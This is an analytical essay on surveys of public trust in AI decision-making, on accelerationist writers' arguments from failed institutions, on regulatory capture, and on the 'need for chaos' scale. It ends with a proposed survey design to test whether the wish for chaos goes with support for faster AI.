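In 2021 the psychologist Yochanan Bigman and colleagues reported experiments in the United States and Singapore on how to decide which patients to treat first in the COVID-19 pandemic. Emphasising racial and economic inequality in medical outcomes made people more willing to let an algorithm decide. But the respondents were thinking about doctors, whom people rarely suspect of choosing an algorithm to stay in power, so the result may not apply to politicians.

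Even when AI worked well and trust in government rose, people felt less in control (last column of the table). This is the most awkward result for anyone hoping that AI will win back alienated citizens. One of the two statements used to measure control was that "anonymous forces beyond my control" make the decisions that affect the respondent's life. Agreeing with that is close to political grievance, and people agreed more when a successful machine replaced officials.

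### Who controls the machine

If people saw machines as independent of the institutions that use them, it would matter little to them which institution used them. Schiff, Schiff and colleagues tested this with 4,200 American adults in *Institutional factors driving citizen perceptions of AI in government*. Each participant was randomly assigned to read about either the local sheriff's office or the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) adopting an AI tool, either to predict crime or to review cases for misconduct by officers.

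When the sheriff used the tool, respondents were more supportive of it and more willing to pay extra tax for it and share their personal data. They seem to have applied their existing feelings about the agency to the AI. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors (2025)*, a review of research on public attitudes, calls this "trust transfer" and cites evidence that it also happens with local governments and political leaders.

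Of everything tested in these studies, the misconduct tool came closest to a machine that protects the public from bad officials. Americans overall favored it no more than the tool for predicting crime. Democrats modestly preferred monitoring the police, while Republicans modestly preferred predicting crime. But the misconduct tool belonged to the agency whose officers it monitored, so someone who thinks the police cover up misconduct could reasonably expect them to ignore its findings. The result therefore doesn't rule out support for a similar tool run by an outside body.

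Control also helps to explain why the surveys seem to disagree. Support was high when respondents could think of the machine as their own, as with an algorithm that pursues their interests or a chatbot on their phone. It was much lower when the question mentioned only AI making decisions for politicians, which leaves open who would program it. Respondents also preferred to keep a person involved. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* describes a German experiment in which people consistently saw decisions by AI alone as illegitimate, but were more accepting when AI supported a human. In a 2024 study cited by *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, more than 60% approved of giving AI 25% of the weight in a decision and politicians 75%.

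None of the experiments varied both the honesty of the human official and the independence of the machine, so the original idea hasn't been properly tested. Distrustful people might strongly want a machine to decide if they believed that neither the government nor a company controlled it, but it's hard to think of a real system like that.

### Why this isn't support for acceleration

People can prefer a machine to a politician without wanting AI developed faster. The AI system in the tax experiment checked forms for missing entries and misplaced decimal points. Existing software can do this, so someone who wants the government to use it could also support a pause on more advanced AI. Someone who would like an AI legislator might even want slower development, so that engineers have time to make it trustworthy.

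None of the published results from these surveys shows whether people who prefer machines to politicians also want AI sped up. The closest evidence is two figures in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, which appear to come from the 2019 European survey. Of the respondents, 25% favoured letting AI make important decisions about running their country, and 70% thought digital transformation needed to be controlled to avoid its negative effects. The review quotes a description of this as a "digital paradox", but the two groups add up to only 95%, so they may not overlap at all.

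American figures suggest that the link can't be very strong. In 2021, 40% of Americans favoured giving seats in their legislature to an algorithm. In AP-NORC's September 2026 poll, 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. Opinions may have changed a lot between the two polls, but if the first figure is still roughly right, no more than a fifth of the Americans who would accept algorithms as legislators want AI to develop faster.

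People who want machines to decide presumably trust AI more than most, so they may be less supportive of restraint, as people who trusted AI were in the 2023 American survey. But many people who trust chatbots distrust the companies that make them, which may make them more supportive of restraint. Similarly, 51% of Europeans in the 2021 survey would give parliamentary seats to an algorithm, but more wanted governments to limit the size of Google, Apple, Facebook and Amazon (42%) than to support the companies' growth (34%).

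## How accelerationist writers argue from failed institutions

Few survey respondents want AI developed faster. A small number of philosophers, engineers and investors have made most of the case for speed, and much of their argument starts from the claim that institutions have failed. Their doctrines are all called accelerationism, which holds that societies should speed up technological or capitalist change.

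White supremacists also use the word "accelerationism", in an unrelated sense, for the idea that terrorism can hasten the collapse of society and bring on a race war. The man who murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019 used it this way. None of the writers discussed here calls for violence. Most of them don't want society to collapse either, which distinguishes them from people who score high on "need for chaos", a measure of the wish to see existing institutions destroyed.

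### What each writer distrusts

Nick Land, a British philosopher, gives the bleakest version of this argument in *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, an essay reprinted by the blog Obsolete Capitalism (2017). Land believes that societies are running out of time to think, because events now move faster than anyone can decide what to do about them. He calls this an "implosion of social decision-making capability". He faults all institutions for being too slow, rather than accusing officials of corruption or singling out any institution as worse than the rest.

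Land explains the speed with an idea from engineering. A thermostat keeps a room's temperature steady by negative feedback, switching the heating off when the room gets too warm. Commerce and industry work by positive feedback, because each stimulates the other and nothing brings them back to where they started. Capital therefore "grows in order to grow", and humanity is "its temporary host, not its master". Land doesn't promise that speed will do anyone any good, and he hardly even recommends it, since a process that nobody controls doesn't depend on support.

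Land had been writing about acceleration since the 1990s. A left-wing version appeared in 2013, when the theorists Alex Williams and Nick Srnicek published *#ACCELERATE MANIFESTO for an Accelerationist Politics* on the website Critical Legal Thinking. They distrust governments, which have responded to financial crisis with austerity, and left-wing parties, which they call "hollowed out". They think trade unions can at best soften the damage, and that newer protest movements spend their energy on internal democracy and achieve little. They also argue that capitalism now holds back technology that could be freeing people from work, and produces patent wars and slightly better consumer gadgets instead.

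Williams and Srnicek want acceleration to lead to a society beyond capitalism, built by taking over existing technology and putting it to common use. They insist that technology won't be enough without political action, and they want economic planning. One of their models is Project Cybersyn, Chile's attempt in the early 1970s to manage its economy with computers. They accuse Land of confusing speed with acceleration, arguing that capitalism moves fast but doesn't change direction. Land replied in his 2017 essay that the distinction between capitalism and technological acceleration is artificial, and that left-accelerationism had turned back into ordinary socialism.

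Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is the Silicon Valley version. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* traces its public launch to a May 2022 tweet by "Beff Jezos", the pseudonym of the physicist Guillaume Verdon. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Verdon describes capitalism as a form of intelligence that directs resources to the organisations that use them best. He argues that central control fails because planners rely on models too simple for a chaotic world, information degrades on its way up a hierarchy, and corruption at the top damages everything below. Only the last of these reasons is about dishonesty, so the first two would apply even to an honest government.

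The goal of e/acc is a larger and more intelligent civilisation that spreads beyond the solar system, and its founders have "no particular allegiance" to biological life. Someone who distrusts Washington because their town lost its hospital might not find these views appealing.

Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, sounds more like a politician in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023). The manifesto begins with "We are being lied to" and ends with a list of enemies, including bureaucracy, regulatory capture, monopolies, experts who are "unelected, and unaccountable", and institutions that were once "vital and energetic and truth-seeking" but now block progress to preserve themselves. Andreessen argues that faster development will bring abundance, falling prices and longer lives, and he calls deaths that faster AI development would have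 prevented "a form of murder". Yet he rejects resentment absolutely and attributes it to his opponents, so he would presumably deny that his own argument comes from a grievance.

Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, mainly fears stagnation and world government. His 2015 First Things essay *Against Edenism* argued that without technological progress, one person can gain only if another loses, and representative democracy would probably stop working. In The Spectator's *‘I’ve been allergic to AI for a long time’* (2025), he said that technology outside computing had slowed since the 1970s. He blamed overregulation, failing education and a culture that came to fear science after the invention of nuclear weapons.

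Thiel's fear of world government comes from considering how a halt to AI would be enforced. In the Hoover Institution's *Part II*, an interview recorded in October 2024, he said that stopping people from programming dangerous AI would require someone to "monitor every keystroke everywhere". He argues that only a global state could do that, and that people would accept one only if they were frightened enough. He concludes that the Antichrist, the tyrant of biblical prophecy, would take power by talking constantly about the end of the world and offering "peace and safety".

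AFP's *Tech billionaire Thiel says Greta Thunberg servant of 'Antichrist'* (2025) reports that by September 2025 Thiel was describing critics of AI as "legionnaires of the Antichrist" in private lectures in San Francisco. His examples of a modern Antichrist were people like the climate activist Greta Thunberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of halting AI development.

Thiel repeated the lectures in Rome in March 2026 and then wrote an essay about them with Sam Wolfe, *The Pope and the Antichrist*, published in First Things. The essay is mostly about what Pope Benedict XVI believed about the end of the world. It mentions AI once, in a list of dangers that frighten young people. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, presents the essay as a portrait of the Antichrist as a technology regulator, but the interviews and lectures are much better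 evidence of what Thiel thinks about AI regulation.

### The argument they are supposed to share

Critics and supporters often treat these writers as having one argument, which goes roughly as follows:

1. Existing institutions are stagnant, incompetent or captured by special interests.
2. Those institutions would write the rules on AI, and would use them to entrench themselves and their allies.
3. Fast, decentralised development escapes their control or replaces them.
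4. The dangers of moving fast are smaller than the harm from letting those institutions set the pace.

Therefore, AI development should go faster.

The table shows where each writer stands on the claims about institutions, rules and escape.

| | Institutions have failed | They would use AI rules to entrench themselves | Speed gets free of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land | Yes, they are too slow | Doesn't discuss it | Yes, but for nobody's benefit |
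| Williams and Srnicek | Yes, and so has capitalism | Doesn't discuss it | Only with planning and political power |
| Beff | Yes, because central control can't work | Objects mainly that rules reduce variety | Yes, through markets |
| Andreessen | Yes | Yes, through regulatory capture | Yes, through markets |
| Thiel | Yes | Yes, and the result could be a world state | Doubtful, since AI favours big companies |

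Only Andreessen clearly holds the whole argument. All five writers distrust institutions, but they disagree about what is wrong with them and what should replace them. The table omits the comparison of dangers because most of the writers spend little time on it, although the conclusion doesn't follow without it.

### Stagnation as a reason for faster AI

There is a reasonable case that regulators have held back some technologies, and nuclear power is the favourite example. Andreessen says that President Nixon called in 1973 for 1,000 nuclear plants by 2000, and the United States has never had many more than 100. Thiel wants some deregulation at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines.

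But by Thiel's own account, AI is one of the few fields where progress didn't slow down. If regulators are the obstacle in medicine and energy, the obvious remedy is to reform them. Speeding up AI might even make the problem more visible, by producing thousands of promising drugs that all have to wait for the same FDA officials.

Thiel argues that growth has to come from somewhere, and he told The Spectator that if AI is the only available source, "we would be out of our minds not to take it". *EA as Antichrist*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, reconstructs his reasoning: stagnation inevitably leads to conflict over limited resources, and AI appears to be the only near-term source of technological growth, so people should accept somewhat more risk from new technology in exchange for growth.

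"Inevitably" is a strong word for a political forecast. Even if the forecast is right, it is an argument against stopping AI permanently, and a much weaker one against delaying it. Suppose an economy grows by 2% a year without advanced AI and 3% a year with it. Delaying AI by two years would leave the economy permanently about 2% smaller than it would otherwise have been. That's a lot of money, but far from the desperate zero-sum world that Thiel describes.

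### The accusation of regulatory capture

In June 2023, Andreessen's *Why AI Will Save the World* made regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, central to the debate about AI. Andreessen borrowed the economist Bruce Yandle's distinction between "Baptists", who supported Prohibition because they sincerely thought alcohol was harmful, and "bootleggers", who supported it because they profited from illegal sales. In Andreessen's telling, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear AI, and the bootleggers are executives who want rules that would protect them from competition.

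The economics behind this argument is sound. Suppose a safety law costs every AI developer $5 million a year. That is 0.025% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion, but 25% for a start-up that takes in $20 million, which could easily put the start-up out of business. The large company might welcome the law for that reason alone, whatever its executives say about safety.

In October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist then serving as President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was responding to an essay in which Jack Clark, one of the company's founders, described his fear of the technology he was helping to build. Sacks also blamed Anthropic for a wave of state AI laws that he said were harming start-ups.

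Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied a week later. The company had supported SB 53, a California law that requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Amodei pointed out that the law exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million. In the example above, the start-up would therefore pay nothing, and the large company would be at a slight disadvantage.

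That is a good defence of SB 53, but it wouldn't work for every proposal. If companies needed a government licence to train a large model, the applicants with the most lawyers would have an advantage even if everyone involved had good intentions. Anyone proposing such a licence should take the accusation seriously.

Other proposals hardly fit the accusation. Yudkowsky works for a nonprofit institute and wants an international ban on building more powerful AI, which would hurt Anthropic at least as much as any start-up because it would forbid the company's next product. People who want the government to do nothing can also have financial motives. If AI investors persuade officials to leave their industry alone, those officials are serving the industry they are supposed to oversee, which is the ordinary definition of capture.

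Thiel's accusation, by contrast, is more about political power than profits. On his account, safety advocates are mostly sincere and don't realise that their treaties and regulations would help a future tyrant. Lichtenberg reports that by July 2026 Thiel had extended the charge to Pope Leo XIV, who is open to regulating AI. Lichtenberg replies that this makes discussion impossible, because nobody can argue in good faith about the details of a rule if the people proposing it are working for the Antichrist. That is a fair criticism of the lectures, but in the Hoover interview Thiel makes a point that people can debate without theology: a global ban would need a great deal of surveillance, and a body powerful enough to enforce it could abuse its power. Advocates of a ban need to answer this, and a common reply is that training the most capable models takes huge data centres full of specialised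 chips, which are much easier to monitor than keystrokes.

### Whether speed spreads power

Whether faster AI would decentralise power is the most important question about the argument for anyone who distrusts concentrated power, and the accelerationists' own statements give reason to doubt that it would. Thiel told The Spectator that AI seems "very concentrated on bigger companies", so a few of them may capture much of the return. He added that big technology companies are perhaps "too powerful, too strong". He supports AI anyway because he sees no other source of growth, but that is an economic reason and does not depend on AI freeing people from institutions.

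Andreessen writes that "markets prevent monopolies and cartels", although he lists both as enemies. He could reply that they survive only where governments protect them. That is plausible for taxi licences, but it describes the AI industry poorly. Building a leading AI product requires billions of dollars' worth of chips and electricity, and such high fixed costs favour large companies with or without a regulator. Andreessen's better argument is that most of the benefit of an invention goes to its users. He cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep only about 2% of the value they create. However, that estimate covers only economic value. A company could give its users 98% of the economic value of AI and still be the only one able to decide what the AI does.

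A faster pace could also increase the leader's advantage. If a rival is six months behind a leading company and stays six months behind, doubling the speed of progress doubles the gap between their products. A speed-up that applied mostly to the rivals would close the gap, but that is a case for helping small developers catch up, and rules that slow only the leaders would have the same effect.

The best counterevidence is that some companies release AI models for anyone to download and modify. This spreads the use of AI widely, and no regulator or company can easily take back a downloaded model. But users still depend on a few wealthy developers to train new models and keep giving them away.

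Fred Turner, a media historian, argues in an essay on Srnicek and Williams's later work that the historical record isn't encouraging either. Social media's promoters promised liberation and intimacy, Turner writes, but produced data "to be mined by states and corporations". Commentators in 2011 thought mobile phones were bringing revolution to the Arab world, yet Egypt's later rulers became, if anything, more entrenched than the ones they replaced. These examples don't prove that AI will go the same way, but they suggest that people who distrust institutions should be suspicious of promises that a new technology will weaken those institutions.

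*Critique of Accelerationism* (2016) contrasts Williams and Srnicek's left-accelerationist manifesto with the view of Franco Berardi, an Italian theorist and left-wing critic who holds that acceleration by itself only makes capital more powerful. Williams and Srnicek can answer that they never proposed acceleration by itself, but they also describe the parties, unions and movements that would have to take control of the technology as too weak to do it. If the technology speeds up before the left recovers, it will only make capital more powerful, as Berardi argues.

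Thiel is more concerned with power among states. Mulgrave (2026), in *Peter Thiel’s katechon theology*, summarizes Thiel's position as "technological advancement is the enemy of tyranny" and connects it to balance-of-power politics. Competition among several advanced countries could prevent any of them from ruling the world. But it could also put one country so far ahead that nobody could resist it, creating the world government Thiel fears even if safety advocates played no part.

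### Markets in place of trust

Accelerationist writers who distrust regulators can rely on competition instead of trusting the companies building AI. Andreessen argues that markets work even if nobody in them is well intentioned, because a seller who treats customers badly will lose them. This position is more careful than that of the respondents in the 2023 American survey who distrusted government but trusted AI developers.

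A commenter on the LessWrong post *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* says that e/acc and its critics disagree mainly about whether markets automatically push AI towards human interests. People who believe this see little need for anyone else to do so, while people who doubt it consider e/acc reckless.

Markets are fairly good at punishing sellers who disappoint their buyers, but much worse at preventing harm to everybody else. If a chatbot helps a terrorist design a virus, for example, the terrorist has no reason to switch to a competitor. Economists have known about this problem for a century, and it is the usual justification for regulating pollution. Competition also works by trial and error, as better products replace ones that fail, so it can't do much about a mistake that leaves no survivors to learn from it.

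The e/acc founders have a more mathematical reason for trusting competition. Beff cites Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection. Under this result from evolutionary biology, a population's average fitness rises faster when its members differ more in fitness. The same logic applies to companies. Suppose half of an industry grows by 4% a year and the other half by 6%, so average growth is 5%. The faster half becomes a larger part of the industry, and after one year the average has risen by about 0.01 of a percentage point. If the halves instead grow by 0% and 10%, the average also starts at 5% but rises by about 0.24 of a point. Rules that force companies to behave alike reduce this variation and so slow the improvement.

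The theorem is correct, but it supports a much narrower conclusion than Beff draws. In this example, fitness means growing quickly. A company may grow because it cures diseases or because it addicts teenagers, and selection favours both. The calculation also assumes that a failed experiment harms only the people who tried it. If a single failure can damage the whole population, more variation means more chances of disaster, and some limits on variation would be sensible.

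Thiel told the Hoover Institution that the technologies are dangerous but that "it's even more dangerous not to do them". Andreessen's claim that slowing AI causes deaths gives only one side of this comparison, the danger of delay. His examples of preventable deaths include car crashes, which kill about 1.2 million people a year worldwide. Suppose that AI would prevent all of those deaths, and that a one-year delay would slightly reduce the chance of AI killing everyone. With a world population of about 8.2 billion, the delay would save more lives on average than it lost if it reduced that chance by more than about one in 7,000.

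Andreessen could reasonably argue that AI will prevent far more deaths than that, or that a delay wouldn't make AI any safer. But these would be arguments about medicine and engineering, and would have little to do with how corrupt the government is.

### Distrust that leads elsewhere

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, shares much of the accelerationists' distrust of central authority but reaches a different conclusion. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he proposed "d/acc", in which the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential. He wants to speed up technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them, such as vaccines, air filters and secure software, while being much more careful about AI that is smarter than humans. Defence matters to someone with his politics because people who can protect themselves have less need of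 a powerful state.

Buterin also reported nine polls of his Twitter followers about who should control advanced AI. In all nine, a majority preferred delaying it by ten years to letting a single company, government or international body monopolise it. People who follow a cryptocurrency founder are not a random sample, and they are probably more distrustful of authority and keener on technology than most people, so it is interesting that they chose the delay.

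In a follow-up essay in January 2025, Buterin suggested preparing a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two in an emergency. Large AI chips would run only if several international bodies signed a permission every week. That sounds like the global control Thiel fears, and Buterin tried to limit the danger by making the permission apply to every chip or none, so that nobody could shut down their enemies' chips while running their own. People would still need to place some trust in the signatories and the chipmakers. His broader proposal has a similar difficulty, because it isn't always clear which technologies are defensive. For example, software that finds security flaws can help attackers or defenders, depending on who uses it first.

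The argument for restraint based on distrust of AI companies has almost the same structure as the accelerationists' argument: the companies are unaccountable, fast development gives them more power before anyone can check it, so development should slow down. In the 2023 American survey, people who distrusted AI companies were clearly more in favour of a slowdown. Thiel quotes Lord Acton's view that absolute power corrupts absolutely as a reason to oppose a world state, but it is an equally good reason to worry about a company that owns the only superhuman AI.

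Land's diagnosis may be a better argument for restraint than for speed. If societies are losing the ability to make decisions because change is too fast, slowing it would give them back some time. Land avoids this conclusion only by insisting that it is already too late and the process can't be stopped. That is a prediction about what governments can do, and he offers very little evidence for it.

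### Whose distrust this is

The best-known accelerationists are not people the political system has left behind. Thiel has a fortune of around $27 billion and close ties to the Trump administration, according to AFP, and Palantir sells software to governments. In his San Francisco lectures, he complained that "it's become quite difficult to hide one's money" and that tax treaties and financial surveillance leave wealthy people with only an "illusion of power and autonomy". Most people with a grievance think the system does far too much for the rich. Of the six complaints on Edelman's grievance scale, a person with Thiel's views would probably agree with the two about government and reject the four about business and wealth, so Edelman would class that person as having low grievance.

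Andreessen's tone is similarly at odds with his position. Fortune (2023) called his opening line "ur-populist" and suggested that his attack on know-it-all experts would amuse anyone who had watched Silicon Valley over the previous two decades. He borrows the populist contrast between honest people and a lying elite, but the honest people in his version are mostly engineers and investors.

Accelerationist writers also have money at stake. Lichtenberg notes that the people Thiel casts as the Antichrist's helpers are the same people who would regulate his investments. Cesarale and Pasquinelli (2026), in *The Algorithm and the Antichrist*, observe that the lectures came when investors were worrying about an AI bubble. These financial interests make the writings poor evidence about how ordinary distrustful people think. They don't show that the argument is wrong or that Thiel is insincere, and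 Lichtenberg doesn't say he is.

Survey evidence on the politics of technology entrepreneurs extends beyond a few famous names. In *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites*, Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra (2019) surveyed more than 600 founders and leaders of technology companies and compared them with political donors and the general public. The entrepreneurs were liberal on redistribution, social issues and globalisation but conservative on regulation, a combination that was rare among other wealthy Americans. The researchers attribute it partly to the entrepreneurs' underlying values, not only to their business interests.

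The respondents objected specifically to officials telling companies what to do, which looks very little like distrust of government in general. They wanted the state to tax the rich and pay for more services, so they presumably thought it could do some things well. However, the survey took place in 2017, before the AI boom and before several prominent investors moved to the right, and it did not include questions about the pace of AI. It shows that hostility to regulation was already common among technology's elite and did not depend on the accelerationist theories that came later.

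Nobody seems to have published a comparable survey of e/acc followers, many of whom use pseudonyms. The available evidence is mostly anecdotal. diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), a transcript of an online discussion with Andreessen, includes Beff's account of how the group formed. He had worked in physics and met the others in live audio chats on Twitter, where they enjoyed mocking AI safety and the effective altruists, members of a philanthropic movement that takes AI risk seriously. "We bonded over that," he said. Their targets were people who "seek to control our lives".

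Resentment of being supervised is a grievance, and it may be why e/acc appealed to programmers who weren't rich. But a person can resent supervision without thinking that the economy cheats them. Edelman's questions would not detect this resentment, and e/acc's founding notes don't mention being cheated by the economy.

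## The wish to tear institutions down

Some people might want AI developed faster because they hope it will wreck a society they hate. They would be glad if AI put professionals out of work and left governments unable to cope. The e/acc writers, by contrast, expect faster development to make civilisation larger and richer.

Hatred of the social order leads someone to support faster AI development only if they also expect AI to bring institutions down rather than strengthen them. Someone who thinks AI will make big companies and the police more powerful has no reason to want it sooner, however much they want both to collapse.

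### Need for chaos

Petersen, Osmundsen and Arceneaux (2023), in *The “Need for Chaos” and Motivations to Share Hostile Political Rumors*, describe need for chaos as a wish to wreck the existing order so that something new can take its place. To measure it, they ask respondents to rate seven statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), including "I think society should be burned to the ground" and one about occasionally having an urge to ruin things of beauty. Most people reject these statements, and the average score in a survey of 1,004 Americans was about 2.

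In *Some people just want to watch the world burn* (2021), Arceneaux, Gravelle and colleagues gave the scale to 12,250 people in four countries in December 2018 and January 2019. They then used a statistical method to group people with similar patterns of answers.

| Group | Typical answers | US | UK | Canada | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low Chaos | Disagree with nearly everything | 69% | 70% | 66% | 60% |
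| Rebuilders | Near the midpoint on tearing down institutions, but against destruction for its own sake | 10% | 13% | 8% | 11% |
| Medium Chaos | Near the midpoint on everything | 17% | 15% | 16% | 21% |
| High Chaos | Agree with everything | 5% | 3% | 10% | 8% |

Popular accounts make chaos-seekers sound more common than this. Science News' *Why some chaos-seekers just want to watch the world burn* puts them at about 15% of the US population, which matches the Rebuilders and the High Chaos group combined. But only the High Chaos group clearly wants destruction. The Rebuilders' average answer on burning society to the ground was 3.9, just below the midpoint of 4, so a typical Rebuilder is undecided. The description of Elwood's (2021) podcast interview with Arceneaux, *Why do some people want to watch the world burn?*, gives a figure of around 40%, which includes people who merely didn't disagree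 with such statements.

### Status loss and hostile rumours

Petersen and colleagues think need for chaos develops when people who crave status feel that society has denied it to them. Such people may see disorder as their best chance of rising. In a survey of 2,163 white and Black Americans, need for chaos was most closely linked to people's feeling that they were personally losing their deserved place in society. People who scored one standard deviation higher on that feeling scored about a fifth of a standard deviation higher on need for chaos. Those who felt more strongly that their group was losing its place scored slightly lower.

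Need for chaos differs from political grievance, which is a complaint about who the system serves. A chaos-seeker's complaint is more personal, and chaos-seekers are not necessarily poor. Arceneaux and colleagues cite earlier research that found more need for chaos in middle-income groups than in low-income ones.

Chaos-seekers also spread rumours that damage politicians. Petersen and colleagues showed people real online rumours, such as one that Barack Obama had built a "shadow government". People one standard deviation higher in need for chaos were about 10 points more willing, on a 100-point scale, to share the rumours. Chaos-seekers were willing to share rumours about both parties, including their own. They tended to pick rumours that would mobilise people against groups they disliked or amuse their friends, and were slightly less likely than others to pick the ones they thought closest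 to the truth. *Study finds conservatives with a need for chaos…* (Dolan, 2021) describes separate research that also links a desire for chaos to spreading misinformation.

People who treat political claims this way may have no settled opinion on how fast AI should develop. They could cheer when AI humiliates professors one day and share a rumour about OpenAI the next.

### Doubts about the scale

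Agreeing with any of the seven statements counts as wanting chaos, so people who agree with everything, or who answer as a joke, look like chaos-seekers. Arceneaux and colleagues found signs of this in the Medium Chaos group, whose members tended to choose the midpoint on other scales too. In the US and UK, they also tended to admit that they don't always take surveys seriously. The researchers mostly set that group aside.

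The High Chaos group may have a similar problem. It made up 5% of the American sample and 3% of the British sample, both supplied by YouGov, but 10% of the Canadian sample and 8% of the Australian sample, both supplied by the company now called Dynata. Support for chaos may really be higher in Canada and Australia, but the panels may also differ in quality. Dynata also supplied the American respondents who so often failed Lundgren and Tallberg's attention check.

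Petersen and colleagues anticipated some of these objections. They repeated their analyses without the 5% of respondents who scored highest. They also interviewed some people twice and found that when a person's need for chaos changed, their response to rumours tended to change with it. In one survey they kept only people who said they never give joke answers, and dropped anyone who rated four very different politicians identically. The link between need for chaos and sharing rumours remained, but at 4 points it was the smallest in any of their surveys. A smaller link is what one would expect if insincere answers had inflated the others, though the surveys also differed in other ways.

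Their remaining safeguard was to add two statements in favour of order, which a real chaos-seeker should reject. Bertrams and Krispenz (2026), in *Initial examination of the Need for Chaos (Revised) Scale in German*, tested the scale on 817 German speakers and found that answers to these two statements were only weakly related to answers to the other seven. Someone can dislike talk of "order and clear rules" without wanting to destroy anything. The added statements may therefore do little to identify people who agree with every statement.

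The German results also raise doubts about how many extreme chaos-seekers there are. In the earlier surveys, the High Chaos group averaged about 6 out of 7. At American or British rates, Bertrams and Krispenz should have found 25 to 40 such people, but nobody in their sample scored above 5.3. They recruited through Prolific, so their respondents weren't representative and may have been unusually attentive. Still, some of the High Chaos group may not have been reading the questions.

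Bertrams and Krispenz found only a weak link between need for chaos and seeing oneself as low in society (a correlation of −0.10), which gives the theory about status little support. Need for chaos correlated much more strongly, at 0.48, with believing that political violence can be justified. Part of that link may be true by definition, since a person who wants society burned down has already accepted a good deal of violence. *The Dark Side of Ideology* makes the same objection to a scale of left-wing authoritarianism. A link between need for chaos and views on AI's pace would not have this problem, because none of the statements used to measure need for chaos mentions technology.

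### Opposition to the establishment

Many people want to remove those in power without wanting to destroy anything. *American Politics in Two Dimensions* (Uscinski, Enders and colleagues, 2021) used national surveys from 2019 and 2020 to measure a broader anti-establishment orientation, which combines populism, a tendency to believe in conspiracies, and a "Manichean" view of politics as a struggle between good and evil.

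One study found that anti-establishment orientation is separate from the left-right divide, so knowing that someone is conservative does little to predict whether they are against the establishment. The orientation was linked to support for both Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders, and to acceptance of political violence.

Such a person probably judges AI mainly by whose interests they think it serves. Someone who believes that a corrupt elite runs the country could see AI companies as part of that elite and want them stopped. Another person with the same beliefs could see warnings about AI as the elite's latest excuse for controlling people. A survey that averaged their answers might find no link between anti-establishment views and support for faster AI development.

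### Indirect evidence about AI

Nobody seems to have published a study that compares need for chaos or anti-establishment orientation with opinions on AI's pace. The closest evidence comes from Edelman's survey in late 2024, in which four in ten people across 28 countries approved of at least one form of "hostile activism", meaning attacking people online, deliberately spreading disinformation, threatening or committing violence, or damaging property. That figure includes anyone who approved only of online attacks, so it does not measure support for violence.

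People with high grievance have low trust in AI, which counts against the hypothesis, but the results for young adults complicate this. Among respondents aged 18 to 34, 53% approved of some form of hostile activism and 57% trusted AI. These figures add up to 110%, so at least 10% of young adults must both approve of hostile activism and trust AI.

The hypothesis therefore can't be dismissed by saying that no such people exist. But trusting AI is nearly the opposite of hoping that it will cause havoc. A person who wants AI to wreck society might well answer Edelman's questions by saying that they don't trust it, and would then be counted among AI's critics despite supporting acceleration.

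### Attacks on the AI industry

People can also direct the wish to destroy at AI itself. Wilkins (2026), in *Protestors Ransack AI Lab*, reported that in September 2026 vandals left graffiti at an AI lab calling on people to burn data centres. They damaged two offices in Montreal, one belonging to the research institute Mila, according to a report on a Russian technology site, *В Монреале разгромили офисы двух ИИ-компаний и оставили призыв «Сожгите дата-центры»* (Darth Sahara, 2026).

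The San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was attacked on 10 April, according to Maxwell (2026) in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*. The man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail appeared in court in July, when details about his mental health emerged, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). An accusation against one man is very weak evidence of what aggrieved people in general want.

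Disputes over data centres involve far more people. *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) describes threats against local officials and arrests at public meetings. But *At least 37 people arrested in 2026 so far for protesting* (Morales, 2026) found that most of the people arrested by early August had acted peacefully and broken only "petty rules". Someone who goes to a council meeting to argue against a data centre is using an institution, and probably wouldn't score high on need for chaos. Thirty-seven arrests across the country is also a tiny number, given that most Americans opposed new data centres in their area by the summer.

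A few of the more destructive incidents may still involve chaos-seekers. In the United States, Arceneaux and colleagues found that people in the High Chaos group rated their chances of joining an illegal protest 2.8 points higher on a 0-to-10 scale than people in the Low Chaos group did. In Britain the difference was only 0.9 points. But a person could attack a data centre out of fear of AI, with no wish to damage anything else.

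News reports are also bound to miss the people the hypothesis is about. Unlike someone who attacks a building to stop AI, a person who hopes AI will bring society down only has to wait, which gives reporters nothing to cover. The lack of reports about such people is therefore not evidence that there are none.

### A survey that would settle it

An ordinary poll would be too small to study the overlap between the two groups. If 8% of Americans think AI development is too slow, 5% belong to the High Chaos group and the two are unrelated, a sample of 2,140 would include about nine people in both.

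A better design would start by asking a very large sample whether AI is developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace, with "not sure" as a fourth option. Researchers would then interview 1,000 people from each of the first three groups. Finding 1,000 who say "too slowly" would take at least 12,500 initial responses if 8% of people give that answer, and at least 50,000 if only 2% do, as in Pew's February survey.

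If weighting reduced precision as much as it did in the AP-NORC poll, this survey would have a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference when Rebuilders and High Chaos members together made up 15% of one group and 22% of another. For High Chaos members alone, it could detect a difference between 5% of one group and about 10% of another.

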